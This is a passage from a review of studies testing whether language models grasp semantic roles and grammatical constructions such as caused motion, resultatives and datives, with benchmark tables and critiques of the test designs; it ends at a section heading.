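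Min and colleagues also show how a HANS score can rise for the wrong reason. They added to each prompt an automatically generated graph of each sentence's meaning, which marks participants with PropBank's role numbers. Accuracy rose to 87% on HANS but fell from 91% to 75% on MNLI. The graphs had made small differences between sentences more noticeable, and GPT-4o answered "no" more often regardless of the correct answer, which mostly raises accuracy on HANS.

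Emura and Sugawara (2026) ran the nearest thing to a swap test on 2025 models in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*. They used sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender" and asked whether the bartender blended the cocktail. These swaps are harder than those in HANS because knowledge of the world favours the wrong answer. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini (both 2025) were right nearly every time. However, the researchers had dropped any construction on which a model scored below 80%, which removed the double-object pattern ("sent the friend the gift" and its reversal) for all seven models. The people they tested also scored below 80% on that pattern.

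Emura and Sugawara also mixed sums into the sentences, one word at a time, and asked the models to solve them before answering. GPT-4o did worse on implausible sentences in four of the six remaining constructions than when it could ignore the sums. It often failed on passives such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail". The content words alone, "bartender, blend, cocktail", suggest a sensible event, so GPT-4o seems to fall back on content words and plausibility when it also has to solve sums. Emura and Sugawara compare this to people short of working memory. Their human data point the same way but come from only 14 participants. Four of the seven models, including GPT-4.1 (2025), got worse as soon as sums appeared in the text, whether or not they had to solve them, so messy input explains the result for those four well enough.

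Researchers can also ask models directly about agents and patients. The linguist David Dowty proposed in 1991 that these roles are bundles of properties. A typical agent starts the event, acts on purpose and is aware of it, while a typical patient changes state. For agents, *On the Role of Semantic Proto-roles in Semantic Analysis* found that GPT-4o's role labels agreed closely with its judgements of such properties. Of the participants that it said had started the event, it labelled 90.5% Arg0 and 6.0% Arg1. This shows that its answers are consistent, but they could still be wrong. Asking for the properties didn't improve the role labels, and on OntoNotes it lowered their accuracy by two to five points.

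GPT-4o's accuracy at labelling roles depended mostly on how much of the task it had to do. Given the predicate, the definitions of its roles and all the arguments at once, it chose the right role number for 93.6% of 44,609 arguments. When it saw one argument at a time, its accuracy on Arg0 fell from 95.0% to 78.9%, perhaps because it could no longer see another argument that was a better candidate for the agent. When it had to find the predicates, senses and arguments itself, it got less than 25% of the cases entirely right, and most of the drop in accuracy came from the early steps. The researchers can't rule out that GPT-4o saw some of the annotated text in training, so the 93.6% may overstate its ability.

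Its remaining mistakes have a familiar look. Of 40 patients that it mislabelled in one sample, half were the subject of their sentence, the place where English usually puts the agent. In a sentence about old wineskins, "They would break", it took the wineskins for the breakers unless the prompt also asked about properties. (The study doesn't say what share of all patients are subjects, so it is hard to know how much harder these were.)

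Of the claims made in 2019, the criticism of the ordinary test set has held up best. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) measured how much of each model's accuracy above chance remained after every verb was deleted from MNLI's sentences. GPT-4o kept 71% of it, DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) 64% and Mistral Large 3 (2025) 50%. For GPT-4o, that means about 68% correct on a three-way choice with no verb in either sentence.

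## Familiar sentence patterns with unexpected verbs

In "She sneezed the foam off her cappuccino", the verb supplies only the sneezer, as it does when Ann sneezes the receipt off the counter. The foam, the path and the motion come from the sentence pattern, which linguists call the caused-motion construction. In this pattern, a subject, a verb, an object and a phrase for a path together mean that the subject made the object move along the path. Leaving out either the path or the foam makes the sentence odd, as in "she sneezed the foam" or "she sneezed off her cappuccino".

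The pattern alone doesn't settle the meaning either. "I would take that into account" has the same arrangement of phrases, but nothing moves. Readers have to weigh the words against the pattern, and when the two clash, they often reinterpret a word, which linguists call coercion. In "I drank the bottle", the bottle stands for what was in it. Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, found that larger models can interpret such clashes. A model might represent sentences with the same pattern in similar ways internally and still draw the wrong conclusions from them, so several groups have tested those conclusions directly.

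### The "throw" test

Caused-motion sentences with verbs like "sneeze" are so rare that researchers spend much of their effort finding them. In *Hybrid Human-LLM Corpus Construction and LLM Evaluation for Rare Linguistic Phenomena*, Weissweiler, Köksal and Schütze (2024) searched text from Reddit. A parser picked out sentences with the right grammatical structure, GPT-3.5 labelled each as caused motion or not, and the researchers checked its labels by hand. GPT-3.5 accepted 1,303 of 20,408 sentences, and 632 of those did describe caused motion. Adding 133 sentences from an earlier hand-labelled set brought the total to 765.

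They then asked each model a question of the form "In the sentence '...', is the foam moving, yes or no?" They asked again with "throw" as the verb, as in "She threw the foam off her cappuccino". This version is a control, because throwing always involves motion. A model that answers "no" for "sneezed" but "yes" for "threw" has missed the motion that the pattern contributes. If it answers "no" even for "threw", it has some other problem, perhaps with the question itself.

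The last column of the table, calculated from the others, gives the share of sentences on which a model missed the motion in the original, after excluding sentences on which it failed the control.

| Model (year) | "Yes" to both | "No" to the original, "yes" to "throw" | "No" to "throw" | Motion missed when the control was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B, instruction-tuned (2023) | 69.75% | 12.13% | 18.12% | 15% |
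| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned (2023) | 68.12% | 8.45% | 23.43% | 11% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 57.07% | 11.23% | 31.70% | 16% |
| Gemini Pro (2023) | 43.43% | 12.70% | 43.87% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 43.20% | 10.70% | 46.10% | 20% |
| Llama 2 13B, instruction-tuned (2023) | 5.59% | 1.23% | 93.19% | 18% |

Mixtral did best, with an error rate of 30.25%, which Weissweiler and colleagues take as evidence that all the models struggle with the construction. But only 12.13 points of that are specific to the construction. The other 18.12 points come from cases where Mixtral answered "no" even when the verb was "throw", including any where it was right about the original sentence. Its accuracy on the original sentences is therefore between 69.75% and 87.87%.

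GPT-4 is more than 12 points behind Mixtral overall, but its construction-specific error is slightly smaller, so the whole gap comes from the control. A low figure in the middle column doesn't prove skill, though. Llama 2 13B has only 1.23% there because it answered "no" to nearly everything, and its 18% in the last column is based on about 50 sentences.

### Whether anything moves

The test assumes that "yes" is always the right answer. Weissweiler and colleagues listed the verbs on which GPT-4 answered "yes" both times, and the most frequent were "fling", "chuck", "pull", "teleport" and "slam". The most frequent verbs on which it switched from "no" to "yes" were "steal", "eat", "tie", "smash" and "separate".

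In "He ate the crumbs off the table", the crumbs leave the table, so in one sense they move. But a reader asked whether the crumbs are moving, yes or no, may picture a man chewing and answer "no". "She tied the boat to the dock" can describe a boat that hardly moves. With "threw" as the verb, either sentence describes a different event with obvious motion, so a careful reader might switch from "no" to "yes", as GPT-4 did. For "sneezed the foam off", the switch is clearly a mistake. Weissweiler and colleagues did not ask human readers the same questions, so we can't tell how much of GPT-4's 11.23% comes from clear mistakes and how much from switches a careful reader might also make.

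People disagree about such sentences. In *Pushing on LLMs' Knowledge of the Caused Motion Construction*, Ortega Riba, Zaenen and colleagues collected 100 survey responses from students on 33 short caused-motion sentences. The students agreed strongly about verbs of movement such as "eject". They agreed less about "kick", "push" and "squeeze", usually when the preposition was neutral. For example, "He squeezed it into the suitcase" is clearer than "He squeezed it in the suitcase". They agreed poorly about "laugh", "jeer", "glare" and "snore", whatever the preposition was. But a test of the construction needs these verbs, because they don't express motion themselves. The language models settled on one reading of sentences with these verbs more readily than the students did.

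The same three researchers published a revised study in 2025, *Hybrid Human-LLM Corpus Construction and LLM Evaluation for the Caused-Motion Construction*, with 500 new sentences and newer models. They now counted only literal motion, whereas the 2024 corpus had included "I laughed myself onto the floor", which is usually figurative. They also recognised that "no" is sometimes correct, because if someone nearly sneezed the foam off a cappuccino, the foam stayed where it was. They therefore had a program rewrite every sentence as a plain statement in the present tense. "Did people really crane grand pianos to upper floors?" became "People crane grand pianos to upper floors", and an even shorter version was "You crane pianos to floors".

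Every model did better on the plain statements than on the original sentences, so some of the error there came from the hypotheticals. Gemma 3 27B, an open model that Google released in 2025, answered "yes" to both questions about 90% of the time. Most of the other models, which included several sizes of Llama 3 (2024) and GPT-4o-mini (2024), still had trouble.

Gemma 3 1B nearly matched the much larger 27B version, and Weissweiler and colleagues have no explanation. One possibility is that the smaller model tends to say "yes". On the plain statements, the right answer is "yes" for every sentence and every control, so a model that always says "yes" would get a perfect score. Including sentences like "I would take that into account", for which the answer is "no", would have ruled this out.

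The researchers also asked about the destination ("do pianos move to floors?"). Scores fell, mostly because the models answered "no" more often for "throw" as well. Construction-specific errors mostly stayed level or declined.

The language model used to find the sentences missed 36 of the 183 caused-motion sentences in a hand-labelled development set, including "It rained arrows from the sky at any rate" and "I chop up the bacon and crumble it on top". When Weissweiler and colleagues tested all the models on those 36 separately, every model did much worse, and the extra errors were mostly construction-specific. Sentences that one model misses are evidently hard for other models too. The 36 make up 7% of the final corpus but a fifth of the development set, so the corpus is probably easier than ordinary caused-motion English. The filtering was worse in 2024, when GPT-3.5 missed about half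 of the true examples in the development data. But Gemma 3 27B got nearly all of the 36 right in their shortest form, which suggests that the surrounding material accounts for some of the difficulty.

### One form, two meanings

Sentence patterns can contribute meanings other than motion. *Beyond Memorization* (Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues, 2025) used natural language inference to test eight constructions, including the resultative, in which the action brings the object into the state the adjective names, as in "He hammered the metal flat". The researchers collected examples from real text and used a template to make a second sentence for each, such as "The hammering did not cause the metal to become flat", which contradicts the original. The resulting dataset, CxNLI, has 435 items.

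Many of the sentences use verbs that are unusual for the pattern. In "The jackhammer pounded us deaf", the jackhammer deafened us without hitting us, and in "I yawned my way back to the Narrow Neck", the speaker yawned while travelling. The first example is a resultative, a pattern that usually appears with a verb like "make". Such sentences test whether a model can extend the pattern's meaning to other verbs.

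A separate set of 99 items, CxNLI-Distinction, has sentences with the same arrangement of phrases but a different meaning. "A famous emperor buried scholars alive" consists of a noun phrase, a verb, another noun phrase and an adjective, like the sentence about the metal, but the adjective describes the scholars' state during the burial, not a result of it. Linguists call this pattern the depictive. "Burying caused the scholars to become alive" contradicts the sentence about the emperor, while the matching statement about the metal follows from its original sentence. Five of the eight constructions have a lookalike of this sort.

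| Construction in CxNLI | Example | Lookalike in CxNLI-Distinction |
|---|---|---|
| Resultative: the action changes the object's state | I brushed my hair smooth. | A famous emperor buried scholars alive. |
| Caused motion | I threw the stone across the river. | I introduced her to my boss. |
| Intransitive motion: the subject moves | I ran around the track. | They're listening to the same podcast. |
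| Causative "with": something comes to contain something | Samsung flooded the market with advertising. | I use a mouse with my left hand. |
| Conative: an action directed at a target | Marco grabbed at the ladder railing. | Other units exploded at this complex. |

The next table gives the percentage of correct answers with no examples in the prompt and with three solved examples from CxNLI. Random guessing among the three possible labels would score about 33%.

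| Model (year) | CxNLI, no examples | CxNLI, three examples | Distinction, no examples | Distinction, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 88 | 96 | 58 | 57 |
| o1 (2024) | 90 | 90 | 46 | 45 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 74 | 91 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 60 | 79 | 26 | 31 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 59 | 73 | 38 | 35 |
| People | 90 | | 83 | |

The two strongest models matched people on CxNLI but did far worse than people on the lookalikes. With 99 items, a score of 58% is uncertain by about ten points either way, so chance doesn't explain a 30-point drop.

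The human figures measure agreement among the researchers themselves, half of whom have graduate degrees in linguistics, so ordinary readers might do better or worse. On CxNLI, the researchers revised the second sentences until the annotators agreed on 90% of the labels, so the 90% is partly a target they set. The 83% on the lookalikes comes from one additional author who labelled the finished set.

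Solved examples helped only on CxNLI, and only when they came from CxNLI. Three examples from the Stanford inference corpus, a general set of inference pairs written by crowd workers, changed no model's score by more than two points. Scivetti and colleagues infer that CxNLI tests a different kind of knowledge from ordinary inference. The CxNLI examples could equally have taught the models how the templates work, since a sentence like "The hammering did not cause the metal to become flat" is strange without that preparation. For *From Form to Function* (Bonial, Pellegrin and colleagues, 2025), an overlapping group of researchers wrote inference items on the same constructions more freely, and Scivetti and colleagues note that models did better on those items than on the templated ones.

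### Frequent readings and other explanations for the drop

Scivetti and colleagues think that the models default to the more familiar reading of a form. CxNLI can't detect this, because the familiar reading is always the right one there. A model that treated every such string as a resultative would get the metal and hair examples right but the lookalikes wrong. One of GPT-4o's errors fits this account closely. Given "I bought the apples fresh", it labeled "The apples were completely fresh before I bought them" a contradiction, which would be correct if buying the apples had made them fresh. GPT-3.5's score of 26% is also below chance, which a consistent misreading could produce.

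The researchers attribute the habit to entrenchment, the strength a pattern gains from frequent use with particular words. The resultative occurs very often with "make", so a model has a solid example to generalise from. The depictive can go with almost any verb, so the model has no comparable example.

That explanation is harder to accept for the rest of the table. Scivetti and colleagues had no frequency counts and assumed that the lookalikes are less common. But "They're listening to the same podcast" and "I use a mouse with my left hand" are very ordinary English, surely more so than "I brushed my hair smooth". If models fail on sentences like the first two, it is probably not because they have seen too few of them.

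The wording of the test may account for part of the drop. Templates designed for one construction give odd results when applied to another, such as "He caused the lamp to contain his head" for a man who hit a lamp with his head. The correct label can also be debatable. "I introduced her to my boss" paired with "She remained in the same place" is reasonably labeled neutral, but "He spoke to the workers on the street corner" paired with "He changed locations by speaking" is labeled a contradiction. A model that labels both pairs neutral gets the second wrong, even without interpreting the sentence to mean that speech moved the man. Scivetti and colleagues report accuracy but not which wrong labels the models chose, and that breakdown is needed to test the default account. If that account is right, most errors on the causal templates should be "this follows", whereas if the labels are the problem,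 most should be "neutral".

Asking GPT-4o to explain its answer step by step lowered its score on the lookalikes from 58% to 43% and barely changed its CxNLI score. And o1, which reasons at length before it answers, did worse than GPT-4o. These results also fit poorly with a simple default, because a moment's thought should be enough to rule out the idea that burying people brings them to life. Deliberating may make a model stricter about what counts as a contradiction, so that it answers "neutral" more often, but nobody has tested this.

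A cleaner test would change one word at a time. "He hammered the metal flat" and "He hammered the metal cold" differ only in the adjective, and only the first means that the hammering produced the state. If models accepted "The hammering made the metal cold" as following from the second sentence, they would be relying on the form, and neither the verb nor an awkward template could explain the error.

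### Training on the constructions

If models fail on the lookalikes because they lack practice, training might fix the problem. In *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning* ("CxG" stands for construction grammar), Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025) generated tens of thousands of inference items for the eight constructions in CxNLI. They kept the verbs in their own test portion out of the training data. They fine-tuned two small models and gave GPT-4o three of the new items as examples.

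| Model (year) | Training or examples | CxNLI | CxNLI-Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | None | 57 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | Fine-tuned | 66 | 39 |
| Mistral 8B (2024) | None | 49 | 36 |
| Mistral 8B (2024) | Fine-tuned | 63 | 37 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | None | 88 | 64 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Three examples | 91 | 65 |

Fine-tuning raised the CxNLI scores by 9 and 14 points, but it raised the lookalike scores by only 6 points for Llama and 1 for Mistral. Six points is about six items, and two measurements of the same GPT-4o also differed by six points, with a score of 58 in Scivetti and colleagues' study and 64 in Mackintosh and colleagues'. Mackintosh and colleagues conclude that the models learned surface cues rather than transferable meanings.

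The experiment doesn't show whether the models can learn the distinction, because the training data covered only the constructions from CxNLI and none of their lookalikes. Training on thousands of resultatives and no depictives may even make a model more likely to read "buried scholars alive" as a resultative. BERT had the same trouble with passive sentences when every passive in its extra training data had the same label. A further experiment could test whether models can learn the distinction by training them on both the constructions and their lookalikes, then evaluating them on other verbs.

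One of the researchers checked a sample of 100 training items and judged 94 labels correct, but found many items repetitive or trivial, with second sentences that nearly copied the first. In one of the errors they print, from the fine-tuning data, the model's answer seems better than the official label. Given "The carpenter repeatedly hammered at the stubborn nail", the model answered "neutral" to "The carpenter gave up trying to fix the nail". The official label is "contradiction", but a carpenter can hammer at a nail repeatedly and then give up.

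### Which constructions remain hard

*CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) uses minimal pairs instead of inference labels, which small models handle badly. Each of its roughly 43,000 pairs has a sentence with the construction, followed by a right continuation in one version and a wrong one in the other. The model passes if it gives the right version a higher average log-probability per token. GPT-5 (2025), whose probabilities aren't public, had to pick the likelier version instead. Three native speakers also judged each item in a sample of 896, and the table shows how often at least two of them chose the intended answer. The names here are only for illustration.

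| Construction | Sentence | Right / wrong continuation | Majority of people right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditransitive | Anna bought Emma a gift. | The one who received the gift is Emma / Anna. | 100% |
| Caused motion | Anna pulled Emma out of the water. | The one who moved her is Anna / Emma. | 97% |
| Resultative | Anna pushed Emma awake. | The one who became awake is Emma / Anna. | 99% |
| Intransitive motion | Anna ran into Emma. | The one who moved is Anna / Emma. | 99% |
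| Causative "with" | Anna covered Emma with a coat. | The one who provided the coat is Anna / Emma. | 97% |
| "Way" | Tom pushed his way into the room. | He did so while moving / staying. | 98% |
| "Let alone" | He can't help Anna, let alone Emma. | Helping Emma / Anna is more difficult than helping Anna / Emma. | 97% |
| "The more ..., the more ..." | The harder you work, the stronger you become. Anna works harder than Emma. | The one who becomes stronger is Anna / Emma. | 100% |
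| Conative | Anna kicked at the ball. | Whether the ball was affected is unclear / clear. | 68% |

For sentences with two people, Oba and Sugawara also tested a version with the names swapped and asked about both roles. This catches a model that always picks the first name, which would be right about who gave the gift and wrong about who received it. Medium-sized models often showed this kind of lopsided result. In OLMo 2 (2024), an open model whose developers released snapshots from throughout its training, answers were nearly random at first, then the bias grew, and then it shrank as accuracy improved.

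Models of about 125 to 410 million parameters scored between 54% and 67%, where guessing gives 50%. In the Pythia series (2023), scores on most of the argument-structure patterns began to rise above 50% at around 1.4 billion parameters. Scores on "let alone" and "the more ..., the more ..." improved only in much larger models, and even Llama 3.1 70B (2024) still had trouble with some constructions. Further training to follow instructions raised Llama 3.1's scores on the argument-structure patterns but lowered them on "let alone" and "the more ..., the more ...".

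Both patterns require the reader to place things on a scale as well as work out who did what. They were GPT-4o's weakest constructions in CxNLI, though it still scored at least 88% on each. One of its mistakes was on a sentence saying that not everyone accepted Beecher's reputation as a preacher, "let alone as a Man of God". GPT-4o took this to mean that people found his reputation as a Man of God easier to accept than his reputation as a preacher.

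GPT-5 got most of the constructions right, and it is the only leading commercial model from 2025 or later with a result here. However, Oba and Sugawara had GPT-5 write the sentences, then used a language model to check that each one matched its continuation and scored only the pairs that passed. Sentences that GPT-5 tends to misread were therefore less likely to reach the test, and Oba and Sugawara treat its score as an approximate upper bound. There seem to be no published scores on CxNLI-Distinction for models released in 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether newer models still confuse the lookalikes.

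The conative is a special case because Pythia's scores on it did not improve with size and people had trouble with it too. A majority of raters chose the intended answer on only 68% of the items, and all three raters agreed on just 45%. Statements such as "Whether the ball was affected is unclear" are awkward to judge. In CxNLI, the typical question was whether something was the target of an action, such as the Heineken in "I sipped at the Heineken", and the conative was GPT-3.5's best construction, at 92%. The same pattern can be among the easiest or the hardest, depending on which part of its meaning researchers test.

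Unlike the caused-motion study, CxMP has no control with a plain verb, such as "Anna gave the coat to Emma". A small model may therefore fail because it can't connect "the one who provided the coat" to anyone, whatever the construction. OLMo 2 solved about 80% of BLiMP's grammar categories after roughly 50 billion tokens and improved by only a point or two afterwards, while its CxMP scores kept rising until the end of training, several trillion tokens later. Oba and Sugawara conclude that models learn what sentences mean more slowly than which ones are well formed. Without the control, though, some of the later gain may come from the model getting better at relating one sentence to the next. Ordinary vocabulary also helps. When invented words replaced the real ones, Llama 3.1 70B fell to slightly above guessing on four of the patterns.

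## Invented verbs and how far models extend them

Llama 3.1 70B's trouble with invented words on CxMP suggests that some of a model's skill with a sentence pattern depends on having seen particular words in it. Tests with real verbs can't measure how much, because a model may have seen both "spray the wall with paint" and "the wall was sprayed with paint" many times in training. It may have learned each separately, without connecting the object of the active sentence to the subject of the passive one. An invented word avoids this problem because the model hasn't seen it in either sentence. If a model sees "thax" only as the object of active sentences and then predicts it as the subject of passive ones, it must be using some link between the two positions.

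A model that links active objects to passive subjects may have learned to do so only for particular verbs. In *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?*, Wilson, Petty and Frank (2023) distinguish three things a model could learn: that "ball" is likely after "the kid hit the", that whatever people can hit can also be the subject of "was hit", and that active objects become passive subjects for any verb. A new noun with a familiar verb tests only the link for that verb, which a model could have learned from other nouns, so testing the general rule requires a new verb.

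### New nouns with familiar verbs

The same researchers, Petty, Wilson and Frank, had started with nouns in *Do Language Models Learn Position-Role Mappings?* (2022). They taught BERT (2018), RoBERTa (2019) and DistilBERT (2019) the noun "thax" for a thing given and "ricket" for a receiver, using a handful of sentences with "give", such as "I gave a student the thax" and "I gave the ricket a box". Training changed only the embeddings of the two new words (the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model), so it taught no new grammar. The researchers then blanked out nouns in other sentences and checked which new word the model gave a higher probability in each gap, a test on which guessing would score 50%.

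With "give", BERT scored at least 95% on every kind of gap. This held for active and passive sentences, and for both the double-object pattern ("give Ann a book") and the "to" pattern ("give a book to Ann"), whichever pattern it had trained on. The other models scored lower in some cases. The lowest score was DistilBERT's 62.5% on receivers in active double-object sentences after training on the "to" pattern.

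Transfer to other verbs was uneven. The table shows how often RoBERTa put "thax" in the right place in active sentences. In each cell, the first number comes from training on "give" in double-object sentences and the second from training on "give" in "to" sentences.

| Verb tested | Thing given, double-object pattern | Thing given, "to" pattern | Receiver, lowest score in any sentence type |
|---|---|---|---|
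| give | 85.0% / 78.8% | 100% / 100% | 82.5% |
| teach | 97.5% / 92.5% | 97.5% / 90.0% | 98.8% |
| send | 77.5% / 71.3% | 91.3% / 100% | 91.3% |
| tell | 78.5% / 62.5% | 23.8% / 26.3% | 92.5% |

In active sentences like "The teacher told the ___ to the student", RoBERTa preferred "ricket" about three times in four. Petty and colleagues suspected that the model had seen too few such sentences. In the Penn Treebank, "tell" almost never occurs in the "to" pattern. "Send" occurs far more often in that pattern than in the double-object pattern, where RoBERTa did worse with it. "Teach" was too rare in the treebank to compare. Another possible cause is that people tell stories and secrets, not boxes and cameras, so the meaning RoBERTa had learned for "thax" was a poor fit for "tell". But RoBERTa had no trouble with "teach", even though people don't teach boxes either.

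Wilson and colleagues then tested verbs like "spray" and "load", which allow both "spray paint onto the wall" and "spray the wall with paint". "Thax" now stood for the material and "gorx" for the place it ends up. The models trained on 12 sentences with one verb in one pattern, and the test had 5,616 sentences with eight verbs in 78 structures, including "Which thax was the gorx sprayed with?" BERT chose the right word 89.2% of the time, DistilBERT 82.6% and RoBERTa 81.0%. Accuracy was 4.5 to 9.7 percentage points lower when the two nouns came in a different order than in training.

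To see how the models did this, the researchers examined the embeddings, the only thing that training had changed. "Thax" had ended up close to mass nouns, which name substances, and "gorx" close to nouns for countable things. In sentences with several gaps, the models' predictions for the new words correlated at 0.77 to 0.79 with the predictions they had made for those existing nouns before training.

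An embedding for "thax" like that of "paint" is enough to explain the success, because a model will then predict "thax" wherever it predicts "paint". The model only needs to have learned in pretraining, separately for each position, that substances occur as active objects and as passive subjects, without a rule that connects the two.

### A verb with arbitrary preferences

Wilson and colleagues invented a verb, "blork", that resembles no existing one. They picked 12 nouns to which the models had assigned about equal probability as its subject and as its object. Six of these were the only subjects of "blork" in the training sentences, and the other six were the only objects. All 288 training sentences were active, such as "The [subject] has always blorked the [object]".

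Changing only the embedding of "blork" was not enough for the models to learn these preferences, so the researchers let all the weights change. But training could then turn the six objects into words for liquids, making "blork" a synonym of "drink". To prevent this, they added a penalty for any change in the models' predictions on ordinary sentences from Wikipedia and books.

A noun counts as correct if the model gives it a higher probability in its proper position than in the other one, so chance is again 50%. Except in the first row, the scores include only nouns that the model had placed correctly in the training pattern. The example nouns are only illustrative.

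| Sentence type | Example | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | Five BERTs retrained from other random starts (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | The wolf has always blorked the clock | 86.1% | 79.2% | 88.9% | 76.4–84.7% |
| Active, blorker first | Has the wolf blorked the clock? | 75.5% | 66.7% | 74.8% | 63.9–80.4% |
| Active, blorked thing first | Which clock has the wolf blorked? | 54.2% | 53.6% | 49.4% | 49.7–65.2% |
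| Passive, blorker first | Which wolf was the clock blorked by? | 54.4% | 44.8% | 51.9% | 41.0–53.3% |
| Passive, blorked thing first | The clock was blorked by the wolf | 55.7% | 39.5% | 39.9% | 21.4–43.6% |

The models seem to have learned a template in which the blorker comes first, then the verb, then the blorked thing. Questions like "Has the wolf blorked the clock?" fit this template. Ordinary passives reverse the order of the two nouns, which explains why most models score below 50% on them. Where both nouns come before the verb, the template doesn't apply and scores are close to chance. The researchers had even used passive sentences to help decide which stage of training to keep, which should have favoured models that handle passives well.

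Some English verbs resist the passive. "Five tickets cost five dollars" can't become "Five dollars are cost by five tickets", and the models' predictions for "cost" followed the same linear pattern as those for "blork". A model that had only seen "blork" in active sentences might reasonably treat it as another such verb. Wilson and colleagues concede this for the passives, but it doesn't justify the scores on "Which clock has the wolf blorked?", because even "cost" allows questions of that kind.

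They relied on a thought experiment instead of a human comparison. In it, players of a video game can blork only mushrooms, clocks and starfish. It is hard to imagine that a player who hears "I just blorked the mushroom" would be puzzled by "The mushroom was just blorked". There seem to be no published results of this test on larger or more recent models.

Earlier work looks more favourable to models. In *Structural Supervision Improves Few-Shot Learning and Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, Wilcox, Qian and colleagues (2020) trained small networks on about a million words of the Wall Street Journal. After seeing a verb two or three times in active sentences, the networks could tell whether it takes an object, and they extended this to the passive. The two results are compatible because "blork" would share the property of taking an object with thousands of verbs, so a network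 can treat a rare verb like the others in its class, whereas no existing verb shares an arbitrary list of subjects and objects.

### How English speakers judge dative verbs

Learners can also extend a pattern too far, as in "She donated the museum the paintings". Children make such mistakes and later stop, though adults rarely correct them systematically. They somehow infer which sentences are unacceptable from the speech they hear.

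Many linguists who work with constructions explain this by statistical preemption. If a child keeps hearing "donate it to the museum" where "donate the museum it" would have worked just as well, the child concludes that the second wording is ruled out. In the same way, hearing "went" blocks "goed". Under a rival theory, entrenchment, every use of a verb counts, whatever the pattern, so a verb heard often enough in its usual patterns sounds wrong in any new one. The two are hard to separate in people because the sentences that count for preemption also count for entrenchment.

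The restrictions on which verbs allow both dative patterns are less sharp than textbooks suggest. In *Investigating representations of verb bias in neural language models*, Hawkins, Yamakoshi and colleagues (2020) tested 100 verbs that Levin had classified as allowing both patterns and 100 that she had restricted to the "to" pattern. They showed 1,011 people pairs such as "Ava gave him something" and "Ava gave something to him", and each person moved a slider towards the wording they preferred. The resulting dataset, DAIS, has 50,136 judgements on 5,000 pairs.

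The verbs formed a continuum, with a large overlap between Levin's two classes. People liked the double-object pattern better when the receiver was a pronoun than when it was a long phrase like "a man from work". Even a supposedly forbidden verb with a pronoun scored higher than a permitted verb with a long indefinite receiver. The ranking of the verbs was very stable, with random halves of the data correlating at 0.95.

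GPT-2 large (2019) did best of the language models, with a correlation of 0.73 between its preferences and people's across the 200 verbs. A network with more parameters but an older design did worse. *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.50 with DAIS for a small model trained before dative evidence was removed from the data. The slider, like a comparison of sentence probabilities, records only a preference between two wordings.

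### Coercion and preemption with invented words

In the 2026 study subtitled *Models Coerce, but do not Preempt*, Bonial and colleagues tested two ways to handle an unusual combination: reinterpreting a word (coercion, as in "I drank the bottle") and ruling the combination out (preemption).

The coercion test uses short passages that establish an invented noun as a container or a substance and then use it as the other. In one, someone rinses a "glempkit" under the tap, corks it and then sips it. In another, someone blends a "tropmir" with milk and then chips it. English lets a noun for a container refer to its contents much more readily than the reverse, and the two human annotators chose the sipping version in 94% of the 60 pairs. Qwen3-32B (2025) did so in 85% and GPT-5.4 (2026) in 75%. The other five models scored between 49% and 65%, and with 60 pairs, any score below about 63% could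 be guessing. On this test, it is therefore fair to say that the two strongest models coerce, but not that most of the others do. The two passages in each pair also describe completely different scenes, so vocabulary could account for some of the preference.

Some of the evidence on preemption comes from adjectives like "asleep", which speakers use after the noun ("the cat that was asleep") but avoid before it ("the asleep cat"). GPT-5.4 put real adjectives of this kind before the noun 22.5% of the time, compared with 95% for near-synonyms like "sleeping". With invented adjectives, it did so 75% of the time for words like "asneld" and 65% for words like "blelming". People showed the opposite pattern in a 2011 experiment by Boyd and Goldberg, at 62% and 88%. When asked directly, GPT-5.4 still sorted 39 of 40 invented adjectives into the right class, so it recognised the class without applying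 its restriction.

The dative test uses the same idea. Four sentences use an invented verb to mean either a kind of transfer, like "sell", or a kind of transport, as in "The conveyor belt brulmed the boxes across the warehouse floor". The model then chooses between the double-object sentence "Sarah brulmed her sister the document" and "Sarah brulmed the document to her sister". Verbs of transfer usually allow both patterns, while verbs like "pull" and "carry" are more natural with "to". The table shows how often each model chose the double-object sentence.

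| Model (year) | Real verbs: transfer | Real verbs: transport | Invented verbs: transfer | Invented verbs: transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 37.5% | 15.0% | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 40.0% | 10.0% | 35.0% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash (2026) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 30.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (2024) | 32.5% | 15.0% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
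| Llama 3.1 8B, base (2024) | 25.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned (2024) | 37.5% | 27.5% | 35.0% | 32.5% |

The results for invented verbs are mixed. GPT-4o-mini kept a gap of 22.5 points between the two classes, compared with 30 for real verbs, and GPT-5.4 kept 12.5, which is about five choices out of 40. DeepSeek's scores probably don't reflect how it handles verbs, because each pair appeared in both orders and a model that always picks the option in the same position would score exactly 50% everywhere.

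Bonial and colleagues compared these figures with expected rates of 50% for transfer verbs and 0% for transport verbs. They took the expected rates from earlier corpus studies, not from human judgments of the same sentences. The DAIS ratings suggest that 0% is too strict, because people's preferences vary gradually between the two classes. Bonial and colleagues also doubt that this test involves preemption in the strict sense, because the meaning of transport verbs may itself clash with the double-object pattern.

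### Whether the two 2026 studies conflict

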